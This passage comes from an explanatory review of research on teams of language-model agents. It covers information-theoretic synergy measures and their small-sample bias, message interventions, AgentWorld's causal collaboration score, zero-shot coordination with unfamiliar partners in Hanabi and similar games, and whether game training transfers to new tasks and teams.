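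| Three agents' guesses predicted the next group error | no | no | yes |
| Three agents predicted it better than the best two | slightly | no | no |
| Teams whose agents differed consistently | fewest | more | most |

The theory-of-mind prompt seems to have improved the agents' alignment rather than increased their synergy. With this prompt, the group's behaviour became more predictable and its members more distinct, but fewer than half as many teams passed the pair test as with the persona prompt, and a third agent added nothing to the best pair. These results fit that narrower claim better than Riedl's conclusion that the prompt turned a collection of individuals into a coordinated group.

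The evidence for synergy is also fragile. Only about 3.5% of teams individually passed the whole-group test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the positive result comes from pooling 600 teams. The pair test's results depend on the analysis settings. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona teams passed and the theory-of-mind teams clearly failed. When Riedl subtracted the simulated agents' behaviour instead, only the theory-of-mind teams passed.

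Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but teams with both were more likely to win (p = 0.014). Riedl attributes this to agents needing enough alignment to pursue the same total and enough difference to avoid all making the same correction. The analysis used only the first ten rounds, because teams that keep failing play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. The result is still a correlation, since Riedl did not control how much synergy each team had. The theory-of-mind prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0 to 7).

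In tests of other models, personas raised the success rate from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction lowered the rates to 71% for Gemini and 58% for Qwen3. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about what their teammates might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they got stuck. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared 1,159 runs with and without the theory-of-mind instruction and found that teams passed files to one another in much the same way.

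Riedl did not train any weights, so the study offers a way to look for dependence but no evidence that training creates it. Riedl also does not claim that ten agents do better than one. A solo agent that could choose the total would find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by repeatedly halving the range.

### Why small samples exaggerate synergy

Suppose two agents each toss a coin for four rounds, while a third, unrelated coin decides the outcome. If the agents' coins show each of the four combinations once, the pair seems to determine the outcome exactly, because each combination appears with only one outcome. If the outcomes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the data look like exclusive-or, with a full bit of synergy that doesn't exist. One agent's coin alone is less misleading, because each of its values appears twice.

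In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in simulations and tested corrections on brain recordings. With S possible outcomes, R possible values for each source and N observations, the bias in synergy grows roughly as S × R²/N, while the bias in redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. In some simulations where true redundancy exceeded true synergy, uncorrected estimates from small samples showed the reverse.

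Their corrections worked well when the number of observations, N, was larger than 4 × S × R × R. In Riedl's pair test, each guess has two levels (R = 2) and the two agents' next guesses have four combinations (S = 4), so the rule requires more than 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 observations. Ten rounds provide only nine steps from one round to the next.

Riedl subtracts the scores of shuffled data, which resembles one of the two methods in the correction that Lorenz and colleagues recommend. Averaging over many pairs and teams also reduces the noise. But estimates for a single team remain rough, and the analysis of success depends on them. A developer who wanted to use synergy as a training reward would have the same problem, because GRPO needs a score for every attempt.

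### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

Researchers often call a team's behaviour "emergent" when the team seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. One researcher may mean that a team outperforms independent agents, while another may mean that two parts of a model interact. Riedl and Rosas propose that behaviour should count as emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome, which is information available only from the parts taken together. They would keep simpler tests and use information decomposition to work out what each one measures.

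A shared definition would help, but researchers would still have to choose which variables to measure. In the s3 number task, every agent in a successful team can end up with the full list. Their final answers are then redundant, even though none of them could have answered without the others. A researcher who examined the private numbers instead would find that no single number determines the list. Messages are harder to analyze because the researcher must first reduce free text to a few categories. An exact decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more variables, so a study of ten agents has to rely on pairs, triplets or summary figures.

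Researchers have not agreed on a measure of synergy either. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and show that no measure can have all the properties researchers have proposed. For the coding team above, minimum mutual information gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while another measure that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31 bits.

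This disagreement is a serious problem for the pair test. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each keeps repeating its own choice of 0 or 1. The choices are independent, so the two next choices together contain 2 bits, and each agent's current choice provides 1 of them. Williams and Beer's measure compares only the amounts of information, so it counts 1 bit as redundant even though the two bits concern different agents. This leaves 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy, although the agents do not interact.

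Riedl used that measure and checked the results with minimum mutual information, which gives the same answer in this example. Shuffling the rounds would not reveal the error, because it also destroys each agent's own habits. Subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents is a better safeguard, though it removes only the habits that the simulation includes. Riedl and Rosas now recommend checking results with a measure from a different family, which could give a different answer.

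Even a perfect measure of dependence would not show that one agent influenced another. When ten agents all learn that their total was too high, they may all lower their next guess, so their actions move together because of the shared feedback. Riedl and Rosas accept this and advise researchers to vary something at random before making causal claims. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in the measures, but no comparable randomization supports the link between synergy and success. A positive synergy score is therefore a reason to investigate a team further, but by itself it is only weak evidence of teamwork.

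### Changing a message to see what happens

Interventions avoid mistaking a shared cause for dependence between agents. Researchers have hidden one agent's step to see whether the next step changes, and have trained maze teams without messages. A more precise test replaces a message with something else, and what it can show depends on the replacement.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. It separates two effects:

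effect of presence = accuracy with the real message − accuracy with no message,

effect of content = accuracy with the real message − accuracy with a message from another problem.

Suppose a recipient scores 70% with the real message, 68% with a message from another problem and 50% with no message. The real message raises the score by 20 points over no message but by only 2 over the unrelated one, so nearly any message would have helped about as much. In another test, the researchers change one fact on the sender's side and check whether the recipient's answer changes to match.

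*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a placebo, a neutral message in the same format as the real one. The real, hidden and placebo versions continue from the same saved point, so earlier differences between runs can't explain the results. When Park and colleagues deleted messages from TeamGym conversations, they regenerated only the final decision. This isolates the messages' effect on the decision but misses any effect they had earlier in the conversation.

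Interventions can also show that agents depend on each other in a harmful way. In one setting of the strategy game in *TextCraft* (2026), teammates who could chat planned to build an extra command centre in all eight games. They fell behind in producing military units and lost every time. The researchers then edited 16 messages about this plan over three games, and the team won all three. Without the plan, the agents used the chat to choose shared targets and time their attacks. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so it is good evidence that the agreed plan caused the losses, although the researchers edited very few games and chose the setting where the link looked strongest.

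### AgentWorld's causal score

Rerunning a long task once for every action would take a lot of compute. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge which actions mattered. Its 100 main tasks take place in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills have 25 to 55 rounds to reach a goal. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a chat message counts as an action.

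The measure is *causal collaboration effectiveness*:

CCE = number of actions that contributed to success / number of actions by all agents.

After a successful attempt, GPT-4.1 marks the final actions that achieved the goal. It then works backwards one round at a time, marking any action that enabled one it has already marked. The score is the percentage of the team's actions that are marked, or zero if the attempt failed. In one task, a lumberjack gives logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who need them to make sticks and then a magic staff. GPT-4.1 marked 12 of the team's 27 actions, for a score of 44%.

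| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, successful tasks | Chat messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 (implied) | 7.5 |

On successful tasks, more than half of the actions contributed to success. Overall CCE is lower, ranging from 0.125 to 0.320, because the average includes a zero for every failed task, however useful some of the actions were. Shu and colleagues' conclusion from this range that less than a third of actions contributed to success, even for the best model, is therefore misleading. The models' scores on successful tasks are close together, so most of the difference in overall CCE reflects how often each model succeeded.

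The judge seems reasonably consistent. It agreed with a human annotator on 69 of 84 actions, and two other judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order. But "causal" is a strong word for this measure, because it doesn't involve changing an action and observing the effect. The judge marks anything even somewhat helpful, so it may credit a message even if the teammate would have acted the same way without it.

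CCE also measures useful effort more than collaboration. If the goal is to kill two monsters and each of two agents kills one without help, every action contributes and the team scores 1. The judge's record of which actions enabled which would contain no links between the agents, so it would distinguish this case from real dependence.

Sending more messages did not mean better teamwork. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages and came third, while Gemini 3 Flash sent a quarter as many and came first. On failed tasks, 26% of GPT-5 Mini's actions were messages, each taking the place of another action. DeepSeek sent the fewest messages and came last, perhaps partly because it sent its first message in round 5 on average, compared with round 1 or 2 for the others. With only four models, which also differ in general ability, these figures can't establish how much communication is best.

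Switching off the chat gives better evidence that communication mattered. Gemini's success rate was 52% with chat and 22.9% without it, although, judging by the percentages, the test without chat probably covered only about 35 tasks. When one agent could read every message and coordinate the team, the rate rose to 60%. Silent agents given a plan written by people did no better, completing only 17.6% of tasks. Shu and colleagues suggest that these agents got stuck waiting for teammates because they couldn't check on each other's progress or change the plan when it went wrong.

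## Does the skill carry over to new partners, tasks and team sizes?

Training copies of one model together might teach them a general skill, such as reporting what each agent has found, or a private convention that only those copies share, such as using "blue" to mean a dead end. The team's score is the same in both cases until the agents work with new partners.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pick one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1.0, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9; otherwise they score nothing. Agents that train together can settle on any of the 1.0 levers and score 1.0 every time. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. Agents that haven't trained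 together can reliably match only on the 0.9 lever, because nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another, but agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it.

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, gives each agent a different random relabelling of whatever makes no difference to the game. It maximizes

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and φ is a relabelling. An agent that favours a particular 1.0 lever now matches its relabelled partner one time in nine even during training, so it learns to take the 0.9 lever. Jha and colleagues shuffled their agents' names in the s3 study for a similar reason.

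Researchers use three terms for tests with unfamiliar partners:

- **Cross-play** means pairing agents from separate training runs and scoring them together. Hu and colleagues used it as a cheap check before testing agents with people.
- **Zero-shot coordination** is the problem of building such agents. Their developers know the game and can agree on a general training method, but not on a strategy, and the agents have no time to adapt to each other.
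- **Ad hoc teamwork** is an older and broader problem. According to Davidson and colleagues, Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005 and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. An agent joins teammates with whom it has no prior coordination, and it usually learns about them as they work. The teammates need not have been designed to work with strangers.

The card game Hanabi shows how large the difference can be. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give limited hints about colour or number. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards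 were playable.

Twenty members of a board-game club then averaged 15.75 when playing with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with other runs that differed only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can work with people.

### What a shared language changes

Language models can coordinate more easily than the agents in the lever game. If they can exchange messages, one can name a lever. Even without messages, they may all find certain choices obvious, because they read the same descriptions and have learned from similar text. But training by self-play could still create private conventions about, for example, when to report, how long to wait for a reply, or what silence means.

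Copies of one model can make use of their similarity. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in one-shot games without messages. The copies scored above a game-theoretic baseline in most two-player games, especially when they had to match each other's actions, but they were far less reliable in larger teams.

Different models may treat different choices as the obvious one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees an animal, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5. If both players read the light the same way with probability p, using the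 light earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 5 only when p is above 75%.

Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Gemini did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from 75%. The rest of the time it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option until they were told that they were playing with identical copies.

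A shared set of written principles fixed the problem in this game, because all the models then took the guaranteed 5 points. The principles were general advice about coordination. Agreeing on them is much like agreeing on a training method in zero-shot coordination.

### Programs written for unknown partners

Newer models do much better, at least when they have time to experiment. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that play cooperative games. Each model was told to write a program that would do well with programs other agents had written independently. It had up to two hours to revise its program, but could test it only with copies of that program.

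In Overcooked V2, two cooks share a kitchen. On one layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with their own partners and 36 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they hadn't trained with. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 with their own partners and 191 in cross-play. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain these results, because Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and the programs also did well on two new ones.

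Tests in Hanabi used more kinds of partner. The last two columns of this table show scores with bots trained on human game records and with a bot that follows a written set of human conventions.

| | Own partner | Another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot using human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Same, with more randomness in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
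| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network trained by self-play to imitate that program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Separate runs of the method in the second row worked together almost perfectly, but they had all learned habits that suited only each other. The last row shows a possible remedy, in which self-play improves an agent's skill while a program written from human conventions guides its habits.

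Chirra and colleagues also told the models to maximize their score with copies of themselves. The more capable models then did better with copies but lost more in cross-play. The same ability can therefore produce a private convention or a robust one, depending on the goal. This concern applies to the training methods in earlier sections when they reward a team of copies, because that reward depends on how well the copies work together.

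The models' weights never changed in this study, so it doesn't show what team training does to a language model. A trained team that works well with strangers should still be compared with an untrained model instructed to do the same, and this study sets a high baseline for that comparison.

### Other reasons for failing with a stranger

An agent may score lower with a new partner because their conventions clash, because the partner is worse at the task, or because the partner leads it into unfamiliar situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar situations explained most failures in the original Overcooked. Agents did much better with new partners once their training included situations that such partners might create. The original game was therefore a poor test of coordination, and the researchers designed the new version so that this broader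 training wouldn't be enough.

Another cause is that an agent has learned to leave the work to its usual partner. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026), each agent trains as though its partner might behave worse than it really does. The agent's objective is

the minimum over p of [expected score with partner p + (1/τ) × KL(p, actual partner)],

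where KL measures how far the imagined partner p departs from the real one, and a larger τ permits a worse partner. An agent that relies on its partner's effort does badly on this objective, since the imagined partner may stop working. Qu and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of two-player games, a large enough τ rules out big differences in effort. They also report better results with unfamiliar partners, including in a small, preliminary test on fine-tuned language models.

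Self-play doesn't always produce habits that work only between agents trained together. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained small networks to control drones and observers with different abilities. Agents trained by self-play also worked well with teammates trained by other algorithms, even though they had never trained with them.

One way to measure how much of a trained skill carries over is to compare the gain from training in a team of copies with the gain in a team of strangers. Suppose training raises a team's score from 40% to 70% when all the members are copies. When one agent is placed with strangers, the team scores 40% with the untrained version of the agent and 60% with the trained version. The strangers are the same both times, so their ability can't explain the difference, and two-thirds of the gain has carried over. Researchers would again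 need solo tests to separate out individual skill.

### SPIRAL: competitive games and reasoning

Many more studies have tested trained models on new tasks than with new partners. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play in three *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss: tic-tac-toe, simplified poker, and a negotiation game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems from those tests. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7%.

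The trained model also improved at three new games, where its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 19% to 72%. But much of the gain may have come from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves. Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned model won 66% without this training, and the base model won only 0.2% of the time in a dice game.

The reasoning gains are real transfer, but they aren't evidence of teamwork, because the games gave players no reason to help each other and the model took the reasoning tests alone. GPT-4.1's labels of the model's written reasoning suggest that the habit of working through cases one by one transferred more fully than expected-value calculation. Case-by-case work appeared in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records and 28% of the solutions. Models that had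 already received more training gained less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model trained to reason.

### MARSHAL: adding a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), first released as MARS, replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi. It trained Qwen3-4B on the three games separately and together. On harder versions of the games that it had not seen, the model trained on all three improved by 28.7 points in poker and 22.9 in Hanabi. Its partner in Hanabi was always a copy of itself.

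Yuan and colleagues then put the models into two existing multi-agent systems, one built around debate and one, called AutoGen, built around cooperation. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| SPIRAL | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
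| Poker only | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Small Hanabi only | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The model trained on all three games gained 2.1 points alone, 3.5 in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. At face value, about 1 to 1.5 points of the gain appeared only in teams. SPIRAL's gain was larger alone than in either system. This contrast would fit the idea that cooperative practice teaches something that competition doesn't.

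This reading may not hold because Yuan and colleagues used different programs to score the solo and team tests. On one mathematics test, the untrained model scored 40% alone and 81% in debate, and much of that gap probably comes from how the programs extracted answers. Most of the solo gain from training on all three games came from that test.

The case for cooperative practice is also weaker than the paper suggests. Training on tic-tac-toe and poker without Hanabi gave 80.3% in AutoGen, compared with 82.2% for all three games. But poker alone gave 81.5%, the same as Hanabi alone. Differences of one or two points between these models may therefore be noise.

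The errors agents made in debate provide better evidence. On a set of difficult science questions, failures of misalignment between agents, such as ignoring a teammate, fell by 11.5%, while failures of system design, such as formatting errors, fell by about 7%. This suggests that the agents got somewhat better at dealing with each other, though a model that reasons better would also make better use of a teammate's argument.

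### Hanabi and larger teams

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 Hanabi positions from games played by o3. The reward for each move was a language model's rating of it. Copies of the model never played together during training, but their average score in teams of two to five rose by 7.5 points, to about 12 out of 25.

The training also helped with Riedl's number-guessing game, in which ten agents must reach a hidden total without communicating. The success rate rose from 61.0% to 73.0% in one round of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the model also got better at answering questions about events in very long texts, a task it did alone, so it may have won more often because it kept better track of earlier guesses.

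Ramesh and colleagues ran cross-play only with models they had not trained. When they replaced one o4-mini agent in a five-player team with the stronger Grok 3 Mini, the score rose by about 1.7 points, so these mixed teams did not collapse as Hu and colleagues' self-play agents had. Sun and colleagues also had not trained the models in the mixed pairs they tested on split puzzles.

Language also makes it easier to change the size of a team. Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024), in *Multi-Agent Language Models*, points out that conventional Hanabi policies trained for two players can't play with three, because the possible situations and actions are different. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) avoids this problem by representing the game as text. Agents trained by self-play in teams of different sizes could then cooperate with each other and with agents trained by other algorithms. A language model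 can read a longer list of teammates without a change to its design, though the s3 teams pooled numbers less reliably as they grew.

### Which tests researchers have run

This table covers language models whose weights were trained for teamwork or for games between agents.

| What changes | What success would show | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The skill isn't specific to one task, though it may be general reasoning | **Filled.** CoSIR on seven new tasks; Yuan and colleagues on new games and questions; Ramesh and colleagues on number guessing |
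| The team gets larger | The agents have learned a rule that works for any number of teammates | **Partly filled.** Jha and colleagues tested teams of up to 16, but the benefit shrank or vanished in the largest |
| Partners come from a separate training run | The agents' habits don't depend on accidents of one run | **Empty** for the cooperative teams described here |
| Partners are a different model | Outsiders can understand the agents and work with them | **Barely filled.** Qu and colleagues ran a small, preliminary test |
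| The partner is a person | People can understand the agent and benefit from working with it | **Barely filled.** Thirty people played with Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned agents |

The test with people is weak evidence that communication skills carried over, because Peng and colleagues' silent agents did about as well as those that could communicate.

The third row would cost the least to fill, because Hugging Face's version of the number task is inexpensive to run. A researcher could train four teams from different random seeds and build a new team with one agent from each. If the new team pooled its numbers as reliably as the originals, the agents would have learned more than a habit specific to one training run. For a harder test, the researcher could replace one of these agents with a different model, which might send its number only when asked. This would check whether the other agents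 had learned to collaborate or only to broadcast their numbers once and wait.
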